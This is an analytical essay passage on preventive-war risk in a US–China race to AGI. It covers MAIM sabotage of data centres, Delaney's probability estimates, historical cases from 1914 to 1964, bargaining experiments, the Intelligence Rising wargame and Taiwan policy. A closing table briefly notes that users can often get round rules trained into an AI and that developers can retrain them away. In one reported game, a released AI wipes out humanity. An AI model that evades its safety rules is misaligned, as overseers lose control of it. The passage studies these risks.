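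A state could also attack a rival's AI programme directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks already restrains the great powers. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would attack because both would be destroyed.

They argue that if a rival were about to build superintelligence, a state would fear that the rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so it would sabotage the project before the rival could finish. It could begin with espionage and covert interference and, if those failed, move to open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes on data centres. A rival that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance.

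Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage would be fairly easy because AI projects depend on a few large data centres, which are visible and hard to protect. Burying a data centre would make it safer from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still reach it. Rivals would also have a reason to attack before construction finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

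To keep sabotage from growing into a war, they also recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to different kinds of AI project, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals do not attack ordinary commercial services by mistake. If all this worked, no one would need to attack, and the stand-off would postpone superintelligence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in one respect, because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, based on a judgement about what its rival's project might become. If deterrence failed, the result would be a preventive attack on a nuclear power.

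### Would China do it?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but notes that Russia might have a stronger motive because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

The first claim is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Delaney gives this claim a probability of about 70%. It concerns what Chinese leaders would believe, and they could expect this loss even though it is doubtful that superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent. They might also fear that the Americans would lose control of their system, which could be just as bad for China.

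To act on this fear, Chinese leaders would have to detect the American project in time. Delaney thinks they probably could, since China has capable spies and American laboratories are unlikely to keep them out. AI progress over months or years would also allow China to notice and respond, though very fast progress could take it by surprise and very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead.

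Good intelligence on American laboratories might not be enough, however. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence. Even if they knew exactly what a laboratory was doing, they would still have to predict how its work would affect the balance of power, which is harder.

The second claim is that China would then act and delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney gives this a probability of about 60%. The main argument for it is the commitment problem, meaning that China could not rely on an American promise to leave its government alone after the race. Delaney suggests that American developers could build the promise into the AI, so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that the United States would bind itself in this way.

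The risk of retaliation is the best reason for China to hold back. No nuclear power has fought a major direct war with another, and an attack on American soil could start one. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, which would make an attack unnecessary. And the United States could expand its programme in small steps, leaving China no obvious moment to attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, and it is probably more careful as a result.

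He adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A Chinese government that would never start a war by attacking data centres might therefore attack them once a war over Taiwan had begun.

The third claim, also at about 60%, is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating other countries. China might make it easier for the United States to back down by limiting its own AI programme too. But American leaders could think China is bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, or decide that backing down would look weak.

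The United States might also be able to carry on despite the attacks by spreading its work over many sites or moving it underground. Delaney answers that AI developers still depend on a few large sites, and that protecting them would take time, during which China might catch up.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%, which Delaney offers as the chance that this process will slow AI by at least six months. But his second claim already includes a delay of that length, so his figures put the chance that China causes such a delay at 70% of 60%, or 42%. The United States then backs down in 25% of all cases and does not in the remaining 17%, which are the cases most likely to lead to a larger war. A Chinese planner who accepted these figures would expect an attack that delayed American AI to have a 40% chance of failing to make the United States back down.

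The estimates depend heavily on the probability of the first claim. If Chinese leaders trusted their nuclear weapons enough to lower that probability from 70% to 30%, the chance of American restraint would fall from 25% to 11%, and the chance of escalation from 17% to 7%.

The worked example suggests which country would be ahead after the attacks, a question Delaney doesn't address. If China destroyed half of American compute and the United States did not retaliate, the American lead would fall from 5 to 2.5. If Taiwan's factories were still running, the United States could replace the lost chips in six months, and its lead would be back to 4.6 after five years. Rebuilding would take longer in practice because data centres also need buildings and electricity. If the United States retaliated by destroying half of China's compute, the lead would return to 5 immediately.

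Strikes on data centres would therefore do a laggard little lasting good unless they forced the leader to negotiate. They would be far more effective if the leader had also lost its supply of new chips. In the case where Taiwan's factories are gone and each country makes 10 units a year, destroying half of American compute at the start lowers the American lead after five years from 2.1 to 1.4.

### Moving the date of AGI

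A successful attack of either kind would delay AGI, whereas players in musical chairs cannot change when the music stops. Strikes on data centres could delay AGI by months, and the loss of Taiwan's factories could delay it by about a year to more than a decade. A trailing power can therefore have a reason to attack even if the attack would not put it ahead, because the delay would give it time to catch up.

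Suppose China were catching up, and its chance of reaching AGI first rose by 3 percentage points for each year of delay. An 18-month delay would add about 5 points, a small gain from a major war. A 13.5-year delay would add about 40. Chinese leaders could not know how long the delay would be, and the war would slow their own programme too.

Delay could also appeal to a state that thinks AGI is likely to escape human control, because it would benefit from more time for safety research even if it stayed behind. But an attack that delayed AGI could also shrink the leading developer's lead, leaving it less time to deal with safety problems. In some versions of the amateur simulation, China steals an advanced American model and Taiwan falls, and the American lead shrinks to eight months or even three. With so small a lead, the American company can hardly stop to fix a dangerous system without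 being overtaken.

The country leading in AI can also change when AGI arrives. If American leaders expected sabotage, they might slow down to reassure China, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope, or they might hurry to finish before China was ready to act, in which case the threat of an attack could bring AGI forward. Their choice would depend on whether they thought China would stop once the United States slowed down.

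Even a successful attack might not settle the dispute that led to it. Strikes on American data centres wouldn't change Taiwan's status, and neither would a blockade that ended without a political agreement. An invasion could give China the island, but it wouldn't stop the United States from building new chip factories at home. As those factories neared completion, Chinese leaders would again face the choice between fighting now and competing later, and this time they would have to attack the American mainland to stop chip production.

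## What past rivalries, experiments and simulations show

The calculations so far assume that leaders respond to an expected loss of power roughly as the theory predicts. Governments have faced this situation before, often with a particular year in mind, and historians have studied what they considered and did. Researchers have also recreated the choice in laboratories and in role-playing games about AI.

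Rendall and colleagues observe that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They cite Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which argues that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power expects a steep decline. Germany in 1914 fits this account. The United States in the early 1950s was also strong and worried about decline, but it did not attack.

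| Who feared whom | Year they had in mind | What they expected if they waited | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany feared Russia | 1916 or 1917 | Russia would become too strong to defeat | Went to war in 1914 |
| Britain feared Germany | 1939 | Britain would be weak at first, then recover | Made concessions and rearmed |
| The United States feared the Soviet Union | 1954 | A Soviet attack could devastate American cities | Rearmed and rejected preventive war |
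| The United States feared China | 1964 or soon after | China would have a few nuclear weapons | Studied an attack, then let China test |

### Germany before 1914

In 1914 Russia adopted an army programme that it planned to complete by 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan.

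Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait another year and a half because the navy wasn't ready. In the spring of 1914 Moltke urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a war before Russia finished arming in two or three years. Jagow later wrote that he had refused. Germany had other options, including better relations with Britain and the larger army it had begun to build in 1913.

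Copeland argues that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, used the crisis of July 1914 to start a general war while Germany could still win, and tried to make Russia look like the aggressor. Many historians disagree. Some think Bethmann took a calculated risk, hoping that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia without Russian intervention. They point to his late telegrams urging Vienna to stop at Belgrade, which Copeland considers insincere. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility for the war across several governments.

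If Bethmann was taking a calculated risk, fear of Russia made him more willing to accept a general war when a crisis arose for other reasons, but it did not make him choose one. Expectations about AGI could similarly make leaders more willing to accept war if a crisis over Taiwan arose for other reasons.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera describes something close to the musical-chairs model. In a passage that Tingley quotes in *The Dark Side of the Future*, Van Evera writes that many Europeans expected that a war or a peaceful shift in power would soon decide who controlled Europe, so they saw little future in which cooperation could benefit them. He thought this belief rested largely on misperceptions, such as an exaggerated faith in attack. If he is right, a mostly mistaken belief that a final contest was near helped cause the war.

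Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor until 1890, had considered the same argument for war. Tingley, citing Jack Levy, recounts that Bismarck once said no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment. He later grew more cautious and said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death".

Germany lost the war, and its monarchy fell in 1918. The Russian state collapsed in 1917, the year Moltke had expected it to be too strong for Germany, but the war did much to cause the collapse. Nobody can know whether Russia would have become as dangerous as he feared had there been no war.

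### Britain in the 1930s

British leaders expected their country to be weak for several years and then to recover. In 1934 a committee of senior officials and military chiefs named Germany as the main long-term threat, and planners aimed to be ready for war by 1939. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy (2008) argue that appeasement was mainly a way to reach that date without fighting. On their reading, ministers understood the German threat but thought Britain would have better odds once rearmament took effect.

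Britain and France could have attacked while Germany was still weak, for example when German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936. They could also have fought for Czechoslovakia in September 1938. That month Hastings Ismay, the secretary of Britain's main defence committee, advised that if war had to come, it would be better to delay it by six to twelve months. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain accepted Germany's demands at Munich, and Britain went to war a year later with more modern fighters and better radar coverage.

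Critics reply that Chamberlain also hoped for a lasting peace, and that Germany used the year too. It took over Czech tanks and arms factories and no longer had to worry about the Czech army. Historians still dispute whether Britain gained more from the delay than Germany did.

Moltke expected Germany's odds to get worse, while Ismay expected Britain's to improve, so both men's reasoning fit the theory. A Chinese leader today might have reason both to wait, like Ismay, and to hurry, like Moltke. The leader could expect the army to be stronger in a few years, once it recovered from the purges, but might also think that the American lead in AI was growing.

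In an earlier article on the same period, Ripsman and Levy say that leaders' time horizons are extremely hard to measure. They also say that democratic leaders tend to have short horizons, which weakens their reasons to fight over a future threat. If AGI is 10 to 15 years away, most of today's elected leaders would leave office before it arrives. This might make an American president less likely than Xi, who faces no term limit, to start a war over it.

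### The United States and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In April 1950 the policy paper NSC 68 warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might be able to devastate the United States in a surprise attack. NSC 68 recommended quickly building up American and allied forces, after also considering keeping existing policies, withdrawing from commitments abroad, and starting a war. It rejected a preventive war partly on moral grounds and partly because bombing might not make the Soviet government surrender, in which case the Soviet army could still overrun much of Europe and Asia.

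Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that interest in preventive war was common among American officers and officials. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he publicly offered to destroy the Soviet nuclear sites. President Eisenhower himself raised the question of preventive war in 1953, but by the end of 1954 his government's formal policy ruled it out.

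Trachtenberg also argues that worries about the changing balance affected policy without causing a war. American leaders were cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt unprepared. By 1953, after the build-up, they were more willing to risk a wider war in Korea. A state that expects to decline can therefore become more aggressive in smaller disputes even if it never attacks its main rival. For China, that could mean harsher pressure on Taiwan's shipping or outlying islands.

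In the 1950s, the United States could wait rather than fight because it could extend its lead by spending more. China has less chance of gaining ground in compute this way while American export controls last, so American restraint is only modest evidence that China would hold back.

The restraint also had limits. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a case where the United States risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. Even then, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade, a dangerous form of coercion, over an immediate air strike. A Chinese government that feared American AI might likewise prefer a blockade of Taiwan to an invasion.

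### The United States and the Chinese bomb

Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese nuclear weapon. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against China's programme or accept American action (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes, sabotage by agents inside China, and raids by Nationalist forces from Taiwan.

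In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that attacking China's nuclear programme was not worth the risk. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the military balance very little. He also doubted that the United States knew where all the important sites were, and thought an attack might only delay the programme. In September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack and preferred to let China carry out its nuclear test.

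China tested a nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. In August, American intelligence had predicted that the test would come after the end of the year, even though satellites had photographed the test site. Analysts knew the tower was nearly ready. They thought China didn't have enough plutonium, but the bomb used uranium.

Robert Johnson's argument depended on his belief that the bomb would not matter very much. A Chinese planner who thought the same about AGI would also choose to wait. One who expected AGI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage would have to reject the main reason for American restraint in 1964. But incomplete intelligence and the prospect of only a temporary delay would still be reasons to hold back.

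### Counting wars and restraint

Four cases cannot show how often a state that fears decline goes to war. Bell and Johnson look for a wider pattern in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). Most statistical work uses states' power at the time, but preventive war depends on what leaders expect later. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to predict future power, and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against another. They found that as a state's estimated future chance of winning rises, the other state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

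This supports the theory's main prediction, but wars are rare, so a large proportional increase can still leave a small risk. If a pair of rivals had a 0.5% chance of war each year and an expected shift doubled it, the chance of war that year would still be only 1%. The expected shifts are also researchers' forecasts, which may differ from what leaders believed. This problem would be worse for AGI, which has no precedent in the data.

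In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if their foreign policy interests differed widely, and if the country building the weapon was highly autocratic. China and the United States fought each other in Korea and have very different interests, so two of the three conditions hold for a Chinese attack on American AI. The comparison is limited, though, because data centres are not nuclear facilities and the United States already has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

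Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce a serious selection problem by including attacks that states only considered. Wars are well documented, but a decision not to attack may leave only a secret memorandum, or no record at all if nobody proposed an attack. Suppose that 100 states expected a rival to overtake them. Five attacked, 15 seriously discussed an attack, and 80 never considered one. A historian who knew about all five wars but only five of the discussions would think that half of the states that expected to be overtaken went to war. Finding the other ten discussions would lower the estimate to 25%, still well above the true figure of 5%.

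Researchers also cannot observe some effects of preventive threats. If a country gave up a weapons programme because it feared an attack, there might be no programme and no attack to count. The historical record may therefore exaggerate how often fear of decline leads to war while understating how much that fear affects what states do.

### A longer future can favour fighting

Experimenters avoid the selection problem because they can record every choice. In many experiments, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, since each can punish the other later. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested a situation in which the loser of a fight can never fight again and so cannot punish anyone.

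In one experiment, 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, were paid according to the points they won. In each match, two students competed over a prize of 100 points per round, and each had to spend 30 points on arms. If both chose to settle, they split the prize and each kept 20 points after paying for arms, in that round and every later one.

If either student chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner made 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. In every later round, the winner received the full 100 points and no longer had to spend points on arms, while the loser received nothing. The students knew the chance of another round when they chose. The experimenters called the options "split" and "flip" to avoid suggesting a war.

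| Chance of another round | Average points per student if both settle | Average points per student after a fight | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students fought much more often when the match might continue. Few pairs settled in those matches, because one student could start a fight even if the other wanted peace.

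A longer future favours fighting here because a settlement leaves both sides paying for arms indefinitely. A fight destroys something once but ends that expense. Let p be the chance of another round, A the two sides' total spending on arms per round, and D the amount that a fight destroys. On average there are p/(1 − p) more rounds, so fighting is better for an average player if

Ap/(1 − p) > D.

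In the experiment, A was 60 and D was 30. With a 50% chance of another round, students could expect one more round on average, so a fight would save the pair 60 points and destroy 30. With these numbers, fighting is better whenever the chance of another round is above one-third.

The effect is stronger if players can choose how much to spend on arms. In a version of the model where a fight destroys half of one round's prize, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's arms spending, so the prospect of a longer rivalry makes peace more expensive.

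The students' behaviour fits this reasoning only roughly. About 54% chose to fight more often when the chance of another round was 50% or 75% than when there was no chance of one. Raising the chance from 50% to 75% had no reliable effect overall, perhaps because some students disliked the risk. Students who could explain afterwards why a longer future favoured fighting were far more likely to have followed the predicted pattern, although the question may have suggested the answer.

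Tingley tested Fearon's model of preventive war, in which one player expects the other to become stronger. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other could accept or force a costly lottery that gave the whole resource to one of them. Bargaining broke down more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially once the players had some experience. A player who will have to bargain from a weak position has more to lose if the bargaining will last a long time.

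The implication for AGI depends on whether the gains from an early war would last after AGI arrived. If AGI would end the rivalry and wipe out those gains, an earlier arrival would leave less time to benefit from them, so short timelines would favour patience. For example, if a war destroyed as much as both sides spent on arms in ten years, fighting would be worthwhile with an average wait of 12 years for AGI but not with one of 3. If the winner could keep its advantage after AGI arrived, it would also benefit in the years afterwards, and the argument for fighting would be stronger.

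The experiment's losers disappear, which fits a war between nuclear powers badly, since the United States could still destroy Chinese cities after losing Taiwan. The experiment also fixed the amount destroyed at 30 points, although wars between heavily armed states usually do more damage than wars between lightly armed ones. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's design, argues that cooperation is more likely if the damage depends on how heavily the players are armed. That assumption seems more realistic for two countries with large arsenals.

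### Forty-three simulated races to AGI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to very advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the United States, China and two large technology companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two policy actions, which it could keep secret, and decided which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the other teams had chosen. The facilitator then decided what happened, often using dice.

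In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its AI system. It often used a cyber operation to halt the leader's research or steal the technology, but a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The facilitators came to think that a state about to lose would probably feel justified in such an attack, because it could see the rival's system as a threat to its existence.

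Players often fought over Taiwan, usually late in the game. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted there mainly to get compute, and its forces seized TSMC's factories. The seizures set Western companies back and sometimes helped China, if it could restart production. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say conflict over Taiwan did not usually decide the game, and that cutting off chips slowed AI without stopping it.

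Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop AI together, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Better outcomes generally came from early cooperation, a pause before the most advanced systems, and agreements that let each state keep its own form of government, while military conflict never improved the outcome.

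These patterns are weak evidence of what governments would do. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and reported the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. They don't report how often the side that was behind attacked. They also decided how much a loss of chips would slow each team, so the finding that chip disruption slows AI without stopping it is partly a result of their own rulings.

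The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America who were interested in AI risk. They often portrayed China as careful about AI safety and more predictable than the United States, but they were guessing at how Chinese leaders think. They also risked nothing by attacking. The game ends once a team has released its most advanced AI, so a player who starts a nuclear war on the last turn doesn't face the consequences.

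The rules also assume much of what is in dispute. TIME points out that the designers expect powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years and built this view into the game. In the Paris game that TIME attended, no team put resources into safety research on the turn when breakthroughs brought human-level AI within reach. One team released a system in 2027 without being sure it was safe, and it wiped out humanity. Gruetzemacher, who moderated, said he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong.

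Such games can still help officials find options and misunderstandings they had not considered. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, started similar exercises at the White House. Officials from several departments tried to predict American and Chinese moves in an AI race and played them against each other. Sullivan told TIME about the exercises but would not say how they ended. Outsiders might learn more from their results than from *Intelligence Rising*, since some of the players would have had to advise the president in a real crisis.

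### A known weapon and an uncertain technology

The leaders in the four historical cases knew roughly what they were afraid of. German officers could count Russian divisions and measure railways. After Hiroshima, American officials knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, even if they disagreed about how many bombs would change the balance of power.

American intelligence analysts often misjudged when a rival would get the bomb. Before the Soviet test in 1949, they thought 1953 was the most likely year. Their 1964 estimate for China was off by only a few months, but by then they had photographs of the test site. Both estimates were too late, even though the United States had already built a bomb itself.

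Nobody has built AGI, so analysts have no example to compare with a rival's programme. They disagree about when it might be built and what it would do for a state's armed forces. The students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment knew the exact chance of another round and what each outcome paid, but a government deciding whether to fight over AGI would have to guess both.

This uncertainty might lead to restraint, because leaders have rarely gone to war over a technology that did not yet exist. It also makes waiting for proof more dangerous for a state that expects a decisive loss. After the Soviet test in 1949, the United States still had several years to respond, because the Soviet Union had to build more bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. If AGI improved itself quickly, a rival that waited for an equally clear sign might have only months.

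## What delay costs and how it can be made safer

A government that waits for clearer evidence about AGI has to keep the peace in the meantime. To do so, it may have to make concessions to its rival, as Britain did in the 1930s, or put up with pressure that it could resist. Either may leave it weaker in the next dispute.

### Concessions that strengthen a rival

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory between them. Each year one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or starts a war that eliminates the loser. The odds of winning depend on how much land each state held the year before, so a state that gives up land now has worse odds next year.

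Fearon finds that the weaker state doesn't fight over the first acre, as long as small transfers of land change the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger state can then always find a demand small enough for the weaker state to accept. Each concession weakens that state further but gives it another year of peace with the land it still has. The result is "salami tactics", a long series of small demands, none of which is worth a war.

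Where the series ends depends on how much land adds to military strength. Suppose the states are neutral about risk and have a discount factor of 0.95. After they reach a stable division, a shock moves 10 percentage points of territory from one to the other. If each point of territory adds half a point to the chance of winning, bargaining gradually reverses the shift, undoing half of it in about 14 years. If each point of territory adds two points to that chance, the shift instead doubles about every 27 years, until the losing state has little or nothing left.

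War becomes possible when a small transfer sharply raises one side's odds of winning. Fearon gives the example of land on the far side of a river or mountain range. Suppose a challenger holds 40% of a territory but has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war costs each side the equivalent of 10% of the territory a year. War is then worth 50% to the challenger and 30% to the defender. If the odds were fixed, both would accept any division that gave the challenger between 50% and 70%. But suppose the 10 points the challenger needs to reach 50% lie across a river, and holding them would raise its odds to 85%. The challenger would then demand more, so peace would be worth only about 7% to the defender. Since war now is worth 30%, the defender would fight.

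Some of what China wants from Taiwan resembles the gradual case. Kinmen, an island group that Taiwan holds a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, would add little to China's chance of winning a larger war. The main island could give China a larger military advantage, like the far bank of the river. China could base submarines on its east coast, where deeper water would make them harder to track, and put radars on its mountains. But Kavanagh thinks, in *A strategy for staying out*, that these gains would be marginal, because China's submarines will soon be stealthier anyway and its satellites will do most of the targeting. If she is right, losing Taiwan would not greatly weaken the United States in later disputes, though Taiwan's government would cease to exist.

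Chips are easier to divide than land. The United States could let China buy a few thousand more each month, and each shipment would change the balance only slightly. But a country may need some minimum amount of compute to build AGI, and if so, the shipment that took China past that minimum would shift the balance suddenly. Since nobody knows the minimum, an American government that took AGI seriously might refuse even small shipments. It would have more reason to refuse any deal that gave China control of TSMC's factories, because the factories would keep adding to China's strength.

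### When a rival knows you want quiet

In the musical-chairs model, the country leading in AI should keep things calm. If Beijing knows that Washington wants calm, it can demand something in return. By the earlier figures, a Chinese threat to disrupt the chip supply would be worth about twice as much if the American government expected AGI to take 3 years on average rather than 12.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) identifies five conditions that make small, repeated grabs attractive: the victim would lose a lot by retaliating, the victim is unlikely to reverse the grab, the grab is easy, the aggressor can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to gain afterwards. A government that badly wants a quiet decade helps create the first condition, because retaliating would end the quiet.

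China already pressures Taiwan in the *grey zone*, meaning coercion short of armed conflict. David Sacks, an Asia specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes near-daily visits by Chinese aircraft and ships. China has also stopped respecting the median line in the Taiwan Strait, which both sides observed for decades. In January 2026, it flew a military drone through Taiwan's airspace for the first time. Taiwan has responded by sending out fighter jets and warships, which wears out equipment and crews it would need in a war. In *Paint it black*, Sacks (2026) argues that ignoring the pressure teaches Beijing that coercion works. It also lets China practise a blockade while Taiwanese citizens lose confidence that their government can protect them.

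Sacks proposes that Washington answer serious acts of coercion with steps that make an invasion less likely to succeed, such as deploying more Typhon missile launchers in the region. It could also tighten export controls. He admits that Taiwan might then provoke China to get more American help, so he wants Washington to decide case by case. He also accepts that China might respond with more pressure, and says the United States must take more near-term risk to preserve long-term deterrence.

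That trade is worth less to someone who expects AGI soon. Suppose the policy raised the risk of war from 2% to 3% a year for two years and then lowered it to 1%. If the average wait for AGI was 12 years, the chance of war before AGI would fall from 19% to 14%. If the average wait was 3 years, the chance would stay at about 6%, because AGI would often arrive before the risk fell.

### Making a quick victory unlikely

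Delay is safer if China doubts that it could take Taiwan quickly. Sacks thinks this doubt, more than Chinese patience, has kept the peace for over seven decades. He supports *denial*, a strategy of giving Taiwan and American forces enough mobile, cheap and hard-to-destroy weapons, such as anti-ship missiles and drones, to make an attack likely to fail. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) collects such plans, including the report *Hellscape for Taiwan*.

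Denial is especially useful against an attack motivated by AGI. A Chinese government that wanted to improve its position before AGI arrived would need a short war, since a long one would take resources from its AI programme and might not end in time.

The main dispute is whether the United States should promise, threaten or refuse to fight over Taiwan. Under its present policy of *strategic ambiguity*, it declines to say whether it would fight. Hass and Blanchette (2026) explain in *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality* that, from the autumn of 2025, the Brookings Institution and RAND brought together scholars and officials who had served under five presidents to re-examine American policy. The participants did not reach a shared view. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* questions whether a policy from a time of fragile partnership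 with China still suits a hostile rivalry.

Kavanagh, writing in the same series, wants the United States to say that it will not send forces to fight for Taiwan, though it could still offer intelligence and supplies. When Washington adopted its policy of ambiguity in 1979, it could have defended the island with few losses. Now each side could lose tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and the war could turn nuclear. She accepts that Taiwan matters to the United States but denies that American security or prosperity depends on it. If China took the island, she expects Japan and South Korea would arm themselves heavily instead of submitting to Beijing.

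*Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* (Swaine, 2025), a Quincy Institute brief, reaches a similar conclusion but recommends a slower change. It would keep the present policy for several years while Washington reassured Japan and South Korea, stated its opposition to formal Taiwanese independence, and helped Taiwan arm, provided it met clear targets. The president would rule out fighting only after these steps. Kavanagh thinks a slow transition would leave the United States exposed to the war it was trying to avoid, and doubts that Taiwan's divided politicians would use the extra time to pay for a strong defence.

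The order of these steps matters for deterrence. Suppose China would have a 70% chance of taking Taiwan if the United States stayed out and a 30% chance if it fought, and Beijing thinks the United States is as likely to fight as to stay out. China's overall chance is then 50%. If Washington ruled out fighting, that chance would rise to 70% unless Taiwan had already built up its own defences. Those defences would have to cut China's chance against Taiwan alone to 50% to keep the overall chance from rising. Even then, China would no longer have to fear the losses and nuclear danger of a war with the United States.

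Swaine thinks that China would still probably not attack, because war would remain costly and Beijing would become more confident of a peaceful settlement. He cites simulations in which a Chinese attack in the near to medium term would probably fail. But he uses them to support his argument about the preparatory period, when American forces might still intervene, so they provide little evidence about what would happen afterwards. He also argues that China has no pressing need to attack, though a Chinese leader who expected American AGI within ten years might disagree.

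Kavanagh's case doesn't depend on deterring China. Staying out could make an attack on Taiwan more likely but a war between the United States and China less likely. For an American government whose main aim is to avoid war with China, this could be a good trade-off, though the people of Taiwan would suffer most of the harm.

Short timelines are a problem for her argument about chips. She thinks the United States would recover from the loss of TSMC faster than China, because American companies own the designs and the design software. She cites an industry estimate that by 2032 the United States should be able to make about 30% of the most advanced chips. But AGI might arrive before then. If the average wait from the end of 2026 is 12 years, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031 is 34%. If the average wait is 3 years, the chance is 81%. An American government that believed the shorter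 forecast would find the temporary loss of Taiwan's chips much harder to accept.

Slow rearmament could also give China a reason to attack Taiwan sooner, because its odds of victory would fall steadily while it waited. The American and Taiwanese governments could reduce this risk by delivering weapons quickly, and by starting with those that help a defender but cannot threaten the mainland.

### A promise not to dominate

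Better defences for Taiwan would not reassure a Chinese government that feared for its own survival. The United States could also promise not to use AGI to destroy its rivals, but the commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make it credible. The paper uses *trampling* to mean an attack on a country's survival by a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

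In the model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which. An aggressive government would gain a lot by dominating the rival. A public promise deters it only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain. If domination were worth 100 and a ruined reputation meant a loss of 10, an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had AGI, and then break it.

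A government can't prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice in advance. An aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, because the war would take away its chance to dominate. It would therefore make the same sacrifice, and the rival would learn nothing. A government can reassure its rival best by putting up something valuable that it gets back if it behaves well and loses if it does not.

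Patell and Guest describe two difficulties that apply to most of the measures in the table. The first is that an incentive that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AGI has made far richer and stronger. The second is that governments change, and so do the people in them, especially once they have great power.

| Measure | What it would require | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Audiences that would punish a broken promise | American voters may not mind, and foreign governments may have lost their influence |
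| Regular diplomacy | Lasting contact between officials | Assurances cost nothing and reveal little about behaviour after AGI |
| Respect for sovereignty written into the AI's rules | Training that makes AI follow them reliably | Users can often get round such rules, and a developer can remove them by retraining |
| Limits built into AI hardware | Technology that may need several more years | AI used for ordinary research could still help to invent weapons |
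| Leaders with a record of restraint | A record that foreigners can see and believe | Leaders leave office or change their minds |
| More control by Congress over first strikes | New laws that also cover secret operations | A short attack by machines may not count as war under the law |
| Assets held by a third party (escrow) | Something valuable enough to lose | The United States might take the assets back by force |
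| Weapons that fire only in response to an attack | Such weapons as a large share of the arsenal | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic loss of key systems after a first strike | A trigger that both sides trust | False alarms, or new systems built without the trigger |

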